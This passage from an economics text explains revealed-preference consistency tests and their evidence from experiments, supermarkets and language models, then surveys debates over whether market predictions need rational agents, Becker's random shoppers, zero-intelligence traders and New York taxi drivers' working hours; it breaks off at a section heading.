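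*How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) corrects for this with a measure of predictive success devised by the economist Reinhard Selten. The measure is, in effect, the proportion of real people who pass minus the proportion of random choosers who would pass. It is close to 1 if everybody passes a test that random choices almost always fail, and 0 if people do no better than random choosers. If everybody passed the two-budget test, the score would be only 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel of consumers and concluded that it can radically change our view of how well economic theory performs.

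Tolerating small violations makes a test even easier to pass. Researchers often accept an index of 0.95 or more, a threshold that Varian suggested, although theory doesn't provide a specific cut-off. In the two-budget test, accepting 0.95 raises the share of random shoppers who pass from 89% to 91%, and accepting 0.9 raises it to 93%.

### Choices that look unselfish

People in experiments often give money away, which some economists have called irrational. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether this generosity is at least consistent, by treating the other person's money as a good with a price. Each of 176 economics students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. In one decision, a token was worth 30 cents to the student who kept it but 10 cents to the recipient, and in another these values were reversed. Across all the decisions, giving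 the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and four dollars.

Only 18 students violated GARP. Of these, 14 would have passed after an arbitrarily small change to their choices, and only 3 had an index below 0.95. Most students faced eight budgets, but Andreoni and Miller added a final session with eleven to make the test harder:

| | Eight budgets | Eleven budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 142 | 34 |
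| Students who passed | 91% | 85% |
| Random choosers who would pass | 22% | 5% |
| Difference | 69 points | 80 points |

Fewer students passed with eleven budgets, but by Selten's measure this is the better result for the theory, because random choosers would hardly ever pass. With only 34 students in that session, the difference in pass rates could easily be due to chance.

The students who passed had very different goals. About 23% of all 176 students kept everything every time, which maximises their own payoff. Another 14% always gave both people the same amount, which maximises the smaller payoff, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them, which maximises the total. The assumption that people want only money for themselves would have been wrong for most of the students, even though nearly all were consistent.

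Even choices that fit one of these functions exactly don't reveal the motive behind them. A student who always equalises the payoffs may care about the other person, or may just be following a rule she learned as a child.

The final session also tested the assumption that more is better. The experimenters fixed a division of points, such as 10 for the student and 130 for the other person, and let the student decide how much every point was worth, from nothing to ten cents. Choosing ten cents gave both people the most money, but 23% of these students were sometimes willing to give up some of their own money to reduce the other person's. A test that assumes more is always better could mistake this behaviour, which may be jealousy, for inconsistency.

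### Children, animals and economists

Harbaugh and colleagues used the same kind of test to find out whether children choose consistently. They gave 11 lists to 31 children aged about 7, 42 children aged about 11, and 55 undergraduates. Each list contained three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and participants circled their favourite. Participants could revise their answers before receiving their choice from one of the lists.

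| | No violations | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Age 11 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random draws from participants' choices | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the youngest children did much better than chance. They failed far more often than the undergraduates, but their average index was almost as high, so their inconsistencies were small on average. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of 7-year-olds can choose rationally, because more people in every group would probably have failed a harder test. In an experiment Sippel published in 1997, 24 of 42 students violated GARP when choosing among eight goods, although few violations were severe.

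Researchers have also tested animals, but less rigorously. In experiments that Harbaugh and colleagues cite, rats and pigeons pressed levers for food. The researchers then required more presses for one food, but allowed enough extra presses in total for the animal to get what it had eaten before. Rats ate less of that food in 87% of cases, and pigeons in 81%. A consistent chooser would do the same, but the test compares only two budgets.

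In the snack experiment, Harbaugh and colleagues first planned to use economics graduate students and faculty as their standard of adult rationality. Most of them chose the extreme options because they knew this would guarantee that they passed the test. They said afterwards that they cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Their choices fitted a utility function for crisps and juice perfectly, but they mainly wanted to look rational. The researchers replaced them with undergraduates who had not yet studied revealed preference.

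### Consistency and wealth

If the efficiency index measures how well people make decisions, it should be related to how well they do in life. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at rates that varied from round to round. The computer picked one round at random and paid out one of its two accounts, with an equal chance of either.

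The average index was 0.881, so removing all violations would have meant cutting a typical participant's budgets by about 12%. The average was 5.1 percentage points lower for older participants than for younger ones, and 3.3 points lower for low-income participants than for high-income ones.

Choi and colleagues compared each household's wealth with the index of the person who managed its finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, an index one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more wealth. The estimate barely changed when they also controlled for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. They conclude that the index measures an ability to make decisions that matters outside the experiment. But this is a correlation from one survey, with 517 households in the main analysis, and managing more wealth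 might give people practice at such choices.

They also show that someone can get a perfect index while making the same mistake in every round. Suppose a participant always puts everything in account A. Her choices maximise the number of points in A, so her index is 1. But in some rounds she might be able to choose either 50 points in A or 100 points in B. At €0.25 a point, she takes an even chance of winning €12.50 when she could have had an even chance of €25. This is hard to justify if she wants money, whatever her attitude to risk.

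To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay out, so somebody who cared only about money should be just as willing to make the mirrored choices. The average index for the original and mirrored choices combined was 0.733. This stricter test assumes that people's goals don't depend on which account their money comes from. Its results also added no information about wealth once the researchers controlled for the ordinary index.

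### In the supermarket

If consistency were a general ability, people who chose consistently in an experiment would also do so when they shopped. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared experimental choices with supermarket purchases for 1,055 customers of a chain in southern China who had bought meat and vegetables every month for two years. In the experiment, they made 22 investment choices much like those in the Dutch study. Their average consistency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated on all four measures of consistency used.

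In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, people's consistency scores agreed more across tasks done in the same setting. The correlations between scores for investing, sharing money, and choosing between ham and tomatoes ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. If so, a person's score in an investment experiment is a poor guide to how consistently she buys food.

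The two settings also differ greatly despite their similar averages. Chen and colleagues applied a test from *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that a consumer chooses at random unless her choices provide enough evidence against it. They kept each customer's budgets but shuffled her spending shares among them 10,000 times. They counted her as an approximate utility maximiser only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions had a higher index than her real choices. In the experiment, 77% of customers passed, compared with 23% in the supermarket. The rest may still have been maximising something, but their purchases didn't provide enough evidence to show it.

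Supermarket records are also harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues calculated the price of meat for each customer by dividing her monthly spending on it, at shelf prices, by the number of kilos she bought. If she bought steak in March and cheaper mince in April, the price of meat appears to fall even if no shelf price changed. The records also leave out anything she bought from other shops. These errors could make a perfectly consistent shopper look inconsistent, and could hide a real correlation between customers' consistency in the supermarket and in the experiment. Correcting the scores for the power of each customer's test didn't reveal a correlation.

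### Language models

Researchers have begun to give the same tests to language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, with 100 simulations for each type of decision. Llama and Qwen scored roughly within the human range, and GPT and DeepSeek scored higher.

These scores are weak evidence about the models' goals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. It also notes that revealed preference theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while researchers have to treat a prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. If one prompt asks a model to act as a cautious pensioner and another asks it to act as a gambler, inconsistent answers may mean only that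 it followed both instructions. *Revealed Rationality* therefore suggests keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that role.

An agent can score highly without calculating utility. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by de Clippel and others (2024), in which people whose choices fitted utility maximisation often relied on rules of thumb that mimicked it. A short program that spends half of every budget on each of two goods would also pass GARP every time. It buys the same bundles as a shopper who maximises x × y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, but it never compares one bundle with another.

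## Whether market predictions depend on rational buyers and sellers

To forecast purchases, an observer can treat a shopper who follows a simple spending rule as a maximiser, provided the rule leads to the same purchases as maximising would. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge all their theories by whether they predict what they are meant to explain, even if they misdescribe how people think.

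### Behaving as if

Friedman's best-known examples are leaves and billiard players. Leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, as if each leaf had worked out where it would get the most sunlight, given the position of its neighbours. No leaf can do this, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that the difference will shrink or disappear if something shades the south side. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. In the same way, Friedman says, firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until one more unit would add as much to costs as to revenue. A businessman may say that he charges his average cost, but Friedman thinks this answer is about as informative as an octogenarian's explanation of why he has lived so long.

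Milton Friedman expected competition to make firms act as if they were maximising returns, whatever their managers were thinking. A firm whose habits or guesses happen to produce high returns gains resources and grows, while other firms shrink unless somebody keeps putting money in. Armen Alchian had made a similar argument in 1950 but drew a weaker conclusion. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) points out that Alchian's firms survive if they make a profit, even if it is not the largest possible. A bakery that earns £50,000 a year when it could earn £80,000 can stay open for decades if its rivals are no better run.

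Friedman also compares maximisation to the formula for the distance a body falls, ½gt². The formula describes a fall in a vacuum, but it works well for a ball dropped from a roof. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, replied that the formula works where air resistance is small enough for the assumption of a vacuum to be nearly true. It fails for a feather. He added that economists can observe people making decisions, even second by second, so getting those decisions wrong counts against a theory just as any other false prediction does.

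Friedman himself points out that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the hypothesis behind it is true. Suppose a tax of 10p a loaf raises the price of bread by exactly 10p. We would expect this from competing bakers whose cost per loaf doesn't depend on how many they bake. But it also fits competing bakers whose cost per loaf rises with output, if demand happened to increase at the same time, and a monopolist facing a demand curve of the right shape. A successful prediction therefore supports maximisation against a rival theory only if the rival would have predicted something else.

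### Shoppers who choose at random

The law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, is probably the most widely confirmed prediction in economics. Textbooks derive it by assuming that buyers maximise utility. *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of a 1962 article by the economist Gary Becker, shows that the law holds even if shoppers don't maximise anything.

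Suppose rice and beans both cost £1 a kilo, and each shopper has £12. She buys a random amount of rice, with every amount from 0 to 12 kilos equally likely, and spends the rest of her money on beans. On average she buys 6 kilos of each. Then the price of rice doubles and her income rises to £18, which is just enough to buy 6 kilos of each at the new prices. Economists often adjust income like this to separate the effect of relative prices from the effect of being poorer. She can now buy at most 9 kilos of rice, so a random choice gives her 4.5 kilos on average. Demand for rice has fallen by a quarter, even though the shoppers' choices don't reflect any preference for rice or beans.

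The points on the line don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, supposes that a shopper spends a random share of her income on rice, and that the probabilities of different shares don't depend on prices or income. If the average share is α, her income is I and rice costs p, she buys αI/p of rice on average. Someone who maximised x^α · y^(1−α), where x and y are the amounts of rice and beans, would buy this amount of rice every time.

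Individual random shoppers are much less orderly. In the example, three in eight would buy more rice after the price doubled. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated such shoppers with income adjusted as above. Their average purchases still violated revealed preference in groups of ten, but not in groups of fifty.

In Becker's other case, inertia, shoppers buy what they bought before if they can still afford it. Suppose they start out spread evenly along the first budget line. After the price change, those who bought up to 6 kilos of rice can buy the same as before, and some have money left over. Those who bought more than 6 kilos have to change. They used to buy 9 kilos on average, and 9 kilos is now the most any of them can afford, so their average must fall unless they all spend everything on rice. If they choose at random from the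 new budget line, they buy 4.5 kilos on average, and the average for all shoppers falls from 6 kilos to 3.75.

The example depends on differences between the shoppers. If they had all started with 6 kilos of each food, none would have changed anything. Becker accepts that, with inertia, a fall in demand is likely but not certain, since it depends on the size of the price change, how varied the households are, and how they adjust when they have to.

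Becker concludes that downward-sloping market demand is consistent with both rational and irrational households, so we can't use it to distinguish them. We can use records of individual choices instead, since people in experiments satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) far more often than random choosers would.

The implications of Becker's result for economics are disputed. Becker saw it as a defence of the main theorems of economics, though not of the idea that individuals are rational. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), an essay on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, draws the opposite lesson. It argues that budgets and the need to avoid losses fully explain the result, and that it is strange to keep the assumption that people maximise utility on the grounds that it makes no difference. The essay compares this to assuming that utility is purple, which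 would make no difference either.

Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reach a similar conclusion from Friedman's own standard. If two assumptions predict equally well, they argue, economists should prefer the less restrictive one, and Becker's is less restrictive. But economists would then lose the usual argument that free exchange makes the best use of what people have. That argument relies on demand curves showing what goods are worth to buyers. If somebody buys a third kilo of rice at £2, it must be worth at least £2 to her. A crowd of random shoppers produces a demand curve of the same shape, but we can't infer from it what rice is worth to anybody.

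### Where prices come from

The economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in the same year. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, he accepted that random and inert buyers would respond to a change in price, but objected that Becker hadn't explained why prices change or where they settle. In Kirzner's view, prices move towards the market-clearing level because people whose plans have failed make better ones, whereas Becker's shoppers never learn from a failed plan. For example, a seller left with unsold rice lowers her price, and a disappointed buyer offers more. According to a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2017), the economist Edith Penrose took a similar position on firms. She observed that economists who write about the "survival" of firms borrow only from the parts of biology in which motives make no difference.

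Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested part of this objection in 1993. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that when people trade for money in such auctions, prices soon approach the level at which supply equals demand. Gode and Sunder replaced the people with "zero-intelligence" programs that named random prices. One version could name any price in the permitted range. The other had to obey a no-loss rule, under which a buyer could not bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller could not accept less than the good had cost it.

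A market's efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible. Programs that obeyed the no-loss rule came close to 100% efficiency, about the same as human traders in the same markets. Programs without the rule were less efficient. Under the rule, prices also moved towards the level that economic theory predicts, although they fluctuated more than prices in the human markets.

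A small market shows how much the rule can affect efficiency. One buyer values a good at £10 and another at £6. One seller can supply it for £4 and another for £8. The largest possible total gain is £6, from a single trade between the £10 buyer and the £4 seller. We repeatedly pick a buyer and a seller at random, have each name a random price between £0 and £12, and let them trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Without the rule, everyone eventually trades. The buyers then hold goods worth £16 to them that cost £12 to supply, so the total gain is £4 out of a possible £6, an efficiency of 67%.

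With the rule, the £6 buyer can never trade with the £8 seller. The £10 buyer and the £4 seller are the most likely to agree, because so many prices suit them both. They trade first 71% of the time, which leaves no other possible trade. The other 29% of the time, both buyers end up trading, for a total gain of £4 out of a possible £6. Average efficiency is therefore 0.71 × 100% + 0.29 × 67%, or about 90%, even though no trader is trying to make a profit.

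Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think results like these refute Kirzner's objection, because the rules of the market move prices to the right level without anyone intending it. However, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that zero-intelligence traders reach the theoretical price only in some markets. The average price at which they trade depends on the ranges from which they draw their prices. It is close to the theoretical price if supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, as in Gode and Sunder's experiments, but can be far from it otherwise.

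For example, suppose ten sellers can each supply one item for £50, and five buyers each value it at £100. Since half the sellers won't make a sale, they should undercut one another until the price is close to £50. But random traders who obey the no-loss rule can agree on any price between £50 and £100. If they split the difference between bid and asking price, the average is £75, and it would still be £75 with a thousand sellers. The market is perfectly efficient, because all five buyers get the item and it doesn't matter which sellers supply it, but the price is well above the predicted £50. Cliff and Bruten got prices to converge in such markets by giving each program a profit margin that it adjusted in response to recent bids and trades. This adjustment is a modest version of what Kirzner said was missing, and it falls well short of maximisation.

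It is also debatable whether the no-loss rule is a constraint or a weak form of rationality. Gode and Sunder's software enforced the rule, and outside the laboratory a firm that keeps selling below cost eventually runs out of money. But nothing stops a shopper from paying £10 for something worth £6 to her. If she refuses, she does so because she wants to keep her money, so part of the efficiency that Gode and Sunder attribute to market rules depends on her goal.

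### Rational buyers who break the law of demand

Becker's shoppers obey the law of demand without being rational, and rational shoppers can break it. Suppose Ann grows 12 kilos of rice and Ben grows 12 kilos of beans. They sell their harvests at the market price and buy what they want to eat. Ann eats two kilos of rice with every kilo of beans, Ben eats two kilos of beans with every kilo of rice, and neither wants more of one food without the other to go with it. Beans cost £1 a kilo.

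| Price of rice | Ann's income | Ann buys | Ben's income | Ben buys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £12 | 8 kg of rice, 4 kg of beans | £12 | 4 kg of rice, 8 kg of beans | 6 kg of rice, 6 kg of beans |
| £2 | £24 | 9.6 kg of rice, 4.8 kg of beans | £12 | 3 kg of rice, 6 kg of beans | 6.3 kg of rice, 5.4 kg of beans |

When the price of rice doubles, average income rises from £12 to £18, as it did for Becker's shoppers. But Ann and Ben together buy more rice, because the higher price makes Ann richer and she is the one who likes rice. If they had chosen at random with the same incomes, their average purchase would have fallen to 4.5 kilos.

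Ann and Ben each satisfy GARP, but their average purchases violate it. When rice was £2, they could have afforded the average bundle they bought at £1, but they chose a different one. At £1, that second bundle would have cost £11.70 out of £12, but they chose the first. Together they want all 12 kilos of rice that exist at £1 and 12.6 kilos at £2, so a rise to £2 creates a shortage that pushes the price up further instead of bringing it back to £1.

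The economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that almost any pattern is possible. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they own. If everyone is rational and has well-behaved preferences, total excess demand has three properties:

- It changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price and therefore every income changes nothing.
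- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

The theorem is that these are essentially the only restrictions. For any function with these properties, and any range of prices that excludes those near zero, some group of rational consumers has exactly that excess demand over that range. The group must have at least as many consumers as there are goods. Its market might have many equilibrium prices, or prices that move away from equilibrium.

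Economists need further assumptions to rule out such markets. For example, if everybody spends each extra pound in the same way, total demand doesn't depend on who becomes richer or poorer when a price changes, and the market behaves like a single rational consumer. Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that market demand slopes downward if rational consumers have the same tastes and higher levels of spending are always less common than lower ones. Peck notes that Hildenbrand's mathematics closely resembles Becker's, but with differences between people instead of random choices.

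The theorem matters less for a single market in which buyers' incomes hardly depend on the price. Few people who buy rice in Manchester grow it, so the example of Ann and Ben hardly applies there. The theorem also assumes that the observer doesn't know who owns what. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that data on prices and on what each person owns can contradict the theory, even without records of what each person buys.

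### Four regularities

Simon asked more generally whether any confirmed fact about markets requires people to maximise. He compared maximisation with bounded rationality, including satisficing, which is a more serious rival than random choice. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he examined four of the most important regularities that economists had offered as evidence for maximisation. The first was that demand curves slope downward. He quoted Becker to show that this fits many kinds of behaviour, and noted that Becker was no opponent of maximisation.

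Another regularity concerns the Cobb–Douglas production function, which relates a firm's or country's output Y to its labour L and capital K:

Y = A · L^a · K^b.

When economists fit this equation to data, a and b usually add up to about 1, and a is close to the share of output that goes to workers. The theory of the firm explains this by saying that competing firms maximise profit, so they hire workers until another one would add no more to output than he is paid, which makes a equal to labour's share. But the value of output also equals wages plus payments for capital by definition. If wages are 70% of the total, 1% more labour at the same wage goes with 0.7% more output by value, so fitting the equation will tend to give a ≈ 0.7 whatever the firms are trying to do. Becker mentions that firms that divide their spending between labour and capital at random would also behave, on average,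 like profit-maximisers with a Cobb–Douglas function.

Simon thought his other two examples counted against maximisation. The standard theory requires a firm's long-run cost per unit to fall at first and then rise as the firm grows, because otherwise competition among many firms would be unstable. In many industries, however, the evidence showed that unit costs stayed level or kept falling at the largest scales.

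The last regularity is that top executives earn more in larger companies, with pay growing in proportion to the logarithm of company size. Robert Lucas derived this from profit maximisation, but he needed special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed. Simon explained it by a custom that managers earn a fixed multiple of what their immediate subordinates earn. If every manager has five subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as they do, a company five times as large needs one more layer of management, and its head earns 50% more. This explanation is simpler, but it assumes the custom without explaining why the multiple is 1.5 or whether competition for managers keeps it there.

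Simon concluded that nothing yet found in aggregate data required maximisation rather than bounded rationality to explain it. He admitted that establishing this would take a much longer review. His four examples show how weak some standard evidence was, but they come from a literature that is now almost fifty years old, so they can't settle whether better evidence exists.

### Which people make the mistakes

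In his 1985 article on politics, Simon went further and argued that even successful predictions often depend less on assuming rationality than on auxiliary assumptions, for example that a firm wants only profit.

Friedman suggests that in a competitive industry, employers' prejudices will have no effect on how much they discriminate. This prediction assumes that employers care only about money, or that competition drives out those who don't. An employer who would give up profit to avoid hiring members of some group is also maximising utility, so assuming that employers are rational doesn't rule out such employers or imply that competition will drive them out.

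Simon's main example is the business cycle. He says that in John Maynard Keynes's theory, workers judge their wages in money and overlook changes in what the money will buy. Suppose prices rise by 10% and wages by 5%. Workers' pay is now worth about 4.5% less, but they think they have had a rise and carry on working. Labour has become cheaper for firms, so they hire more people. If prices fall instead, workers refuse the pay cuts that would keep them in work, and unemployment can last a long time.

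In Lucas's theory, businessmen make the mistake. When all prices rise by 10%, a baker sees that the price of bread has risen but doesn't notice that other prices have too. He thinks people want more bread, so he bakes more. When he finds out that the price of flour and the wages he pays have also gone up, he cuts back.

If everybody in either theory knew the facts, a general rise in prices would change only the numbers on the price tags. Both theories produce the cycle by assuming that a particular group is mistaken, and Simon complains that economists choose the group without much evidence. His description of the businessmen as irrational is questionable, because Lucas treats their mistake as the best inference they can make from the few prices they see. In terms of b = D(U, P, F), Lucas's baker has false beliefs, P, but a sound decision procedure, D. Simon's complaint still holds, because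 an economist has to know who sees which prices before predicting anything.

### Where maximisation makes a difference

Defenders of maximisation can reply that Simon and Becker ask too little of a theory. Friedman accepts that false assumptions can matter, but says critics must produce a theory that predicts better over as wide a range of cases. Random choice predicts which way demand moves, but it gets much else wrong.

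Marcus Shera gives an example in an Econlib article. A mugger stops a pedestrian who has five dollars in his wallet. The pedestrian can open his wallet or keep walking. The mugger would rather not shoot, because he would risk a longer prison sentence, but he will do so to get the money. A pedestrian who works this out hands over the cash, but one who chooses at random is as likely to walk on as if the mugger weren't there. Becker's argument works when a price rise removes options, since even a shopper who chooses at random can't buy what she can't afford. The mugger leaves both options open and changes only their consequences, which affect the pedestrian's choice only if he thinks ahead.

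Many economic predictions are of this sort, including those about fines, pensions and taxes announced in advance. If the government says that a tax on fridges will go up in April, people who think ahead will buy fridges in March. Random or inert shoppers won't, because the announcement doesn't change their budgets in March. Japanese households did stock up before the country's consumption tax rose from 5% to 8% in April 2014.

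Assuming that people maximise can also help predict how large a response will be. Suppose two petrol stations stand side by side, and one raises its price by 1%. Becker's random drivers still spend the same share of their petrol money at that station on average, so it sells about 1% less petrol. Nearly all drivers who want to save money, regard the petrol as the same and can read both signs will go next door. Inert drivers will keep using the station they already use.

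These examples are good evidence against random choice, but weaker evidence for maximisation. A driver who follows the rule "use the cheaper pump", or a shopper who buys early whenever she hears of a tax rise, would behave in much the same way without comparing every possible plan. To separate such rules from maximisation, we need cases where following the rule would leave people worse off, such as when the cheaper station has a queue so long that the saving isn't worth the wait. The predictions about petrol also rely on assumptions about what drivers want, since a driver who goes to the more expensive station because she enjoys chatting to the cashier may be maximising too.

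A market prediction can be very precise even if only a few people are trying to make money. If £1 buys $1.25 and $1 buys ¥150, then £1 should buy very close to ¥187.50. If it bought ¥190, a trader could turn pounds into yen, yen into dollars and dollars back into pounds, and end up with about 1.3% more pounds. A handful of traders with enough capital will do this until the gap is too small to cover their costs, even if most people exchanging currency don't look for the best rate. Traders who bought and sold at random would have no tendency to close the gap. To make this prediction, an economist has to assume that some traders notice the gap and prefer more money to less, but doesn't need to know what any of them wants the money for.

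## Taxi drivers' working hours: one pattern, several explanations

Taxi drivers offer a good test of whether workers think beyond the current day. A New York driver typically rents a cab for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, pays for fuel, keeps all the fares and stops when he likes. His hourly earnings vary from day to day with weather, traffic and the number of people who want a ride.

The standard model predicts that a taxi driver will work longer on days when hourly earnings are temporarily high. One good day makes almost no difference to his lifetime income, so an extra dollar is worth as much to him as on any other day, but an hour of driving brings in more dollars. He should drive more that day and rest on a slower one. A permanent rise in earnings makes him richer, and he may use some of the gain to take more free time, so the model doesn't predict whether he will work more or less.

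Suppose a taxi driver earns $20 an hour on one day and $40 an hour on the next. If he works 8 hours each day, he makes $480 in 16 hours. If he works 4 hours on the slow day and 10 on the good one, he makes the same $480 in 14 hours. But if he insists on making $240 every day, he has to work 12 hours and then 6, which is 18 in all.

### The case for an income target

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* that drivers behaved more like the man who insists on $240. The study used about 1,800 handwritten shift records from 1988, 1990 and 1994 to estimate the elasticity of hours, roughly the percentage change in hours that goes with a 1% rise in hourly earnings. The simplest estimates ranged from −0.19 to −0.62. For inexperienced drivers, the elasticity averaged about −1.

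A fixed income target implies an elasticity of −1. A driver who stops when he has made T dollars works T/W hours at an hourly wage of W, so a 1% higher wage means about 1% fewer hours. Camerer and colleagues concluded that many drivers set their hours one day at a time and stop near a daily income target.

They explained the target by loss aversion, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A driver with reference-dependent preferences compares his income with a reference level, and a dollar below that level matters more to him than a dollar above it. The economist Henry Farber, who became the main critic of this explanation, sets out a simple version of it in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014). In his version, each dollar is worth 1 + α to the driver until he reaches his target and 1 − α afterwards.

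For example, suppose the target is $240 and α is 0.2, so losses count 1.5 times as much as gains. The effort cost of driving a little longer rises with the square of the hours he has worked, and is $30 an hour after eight hours. A standard driver has the same cost of effort but no target.

| Hourly earnings | Hours without a target | Hours with a $240 target |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| $29 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
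| $30 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| $32 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| $50 | 10.3 | 9.2 |

At $32 an hour, he reaches the target after 7.5 hours. Another hour's fares are worth $38.40 to him just before that point but only $25.60 just after it. The effort of driving that hour costs him about $26.40, so he stops. At $50 an hour, he passes the target while he is still fresh and keeps driving. At $20, he stops well before reaching it. The target therefore determines his hours only on days when his earnings are close to normal, here between about $28.20 and $32.30 an hour.

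### Errors in the recorded hours

Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a shift's income by its hours, so an error in the recorded hours also distorts hourly earnings. Economists call this division bias. Suppose a driver makes $240 in exactly eight hours on each of two days, but records ten hours for the first and six for the second. His calculated earnings are $24 an hour for the first day and $40 for the second. Researchers using these records would find an elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings of −1, although neither his hours nor his earnings changed.

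To avoid division bias, Camerer and colleagues replaced each driver's own hourly earnings with a prediction based on what other drivers earned on the same day, which an error on his own sheet doesn't affect. If division bias had caused the negative elasticities, this change should have moved them towards zero or made them positive. The elasticity was close to zero in the smallest sample, but between −0.93 and −1.31 in the two larger ones.

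Farber objected that this method does not remove the influence of anything that affects all drivers on a given day. If many drivers want to get home early on a holiday, fewer cabs are on the road and the remaining ones earn more per hour. High hourly earnings then coincide with short shifts even if no driver has an earnings target. The 1988 sample also covers only three days and the 1990 sample only eight, so a single unusual day could have a large effect.

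### The decision to stop

In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber went on to study how a driver decides after each trip whether to look for another passenger or go home. A driver with an income target should be more likely to stop when he has earned more than usual for the hours he has worked. Farber collected a new set of handwritten trip sheets and found that hours mattered much more than income. He estimated that an extra $100 raised the probability of stopping after 8.5 hours by only 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 15%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. This estimate is compatible with no effect of income, but also with a moderate one.

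Farber (2008) estimated drivers' income targets in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*. He found signs that drivers might have them, but a given driver's target varied a great deal from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Because the target varies so much, it is of little use for predicting when a driver will stop.

*New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (Crawford and Meng, 2011) reanalysed Farber's data with a model that makes targets more predictable. The model draws on a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people's reference levels are what they recently expected. It gives each driver an income target and an hours target, both estimated from his other shifts. On a normal day he reaches the two targets together, but on a good day he reaches the income target first, and on a bad day he reaches the hours target first.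 Averaging over good and bad days can easily hide the influence of income. With both targets, the model could account for Farber's finding that hours matter more as well as for the negative elasticities of 1997.

Crawford and Meng also clarified what the standard model predicts. If a good morning is a sign of a good afternoon, the driver should work longer. If the morning doesn't predict the afternoon, he is only slightly richer and has no more reason than usual to continue. The elasticity should then be close to zero, so finding one near zero is not evidence that he has a target.

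### Five years of electronic records

By 2009, New York's cabs were recording every trip electronically. Farber's 2014 paper uses five years of these records, covering about 5 million shifts by a random sample of 8,802 drivers. When he related each driver's hours to that driver's own hourly earnings, he got an elasticity of −0.10. When he instead used the earnings of a separate group of drivers on the same day, the elasticity for the same shifts was 0.59. Measurement error alone could therefore make a positive response look negative. His earlier objection about holidays also applies to this method, but days when drivers want to go home early push the estimate down, so they can't explain a positive result.

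The elasticity was 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts. A day-shift driver usually has to hand the cab over in the late afternoon, but a night-shift driver can see how the evening is going before deciding when to stop. If drivers had income targets, this extra freedom should have made the night-shift elasticity more negative.

Farber also checked whether earnings on the days in his data were close enough to what drivers expected for a target to matter. With α = 0.2 and a normal elasticity of 0.5, as in the example above, his formulas imply that a target determines a driver's hours when earnings are between 6% below and 8% above what the driver expected. Earnings were in that range on about nine days in ten. (The paper gives a range twice as wide, which contains 98% of days, but Farber appears to have entered 0.5 in the formula where an elasticity of 0.5 requires 2.) If most drivers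 had targets of this strength, the overall elasticity should have been strongly negative, but it was 0.38 even on days when earnings were within 2% of expectations.

The rain in the title refers to a popular application of the target theory, which holds that cabs are hard to find in the rain because drivers make money faster, reach their targets and go home. Farber found that about 7% fewer cabs were on the road in rainy hours, but that drivers earned no more per hour than in dry weather. They spent about 5% more time with passengers but drove more slowly. Since rain didn't help them reach a target sooner, he suggests that some drivers dislike driving in it.

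### The effect of the last good hour

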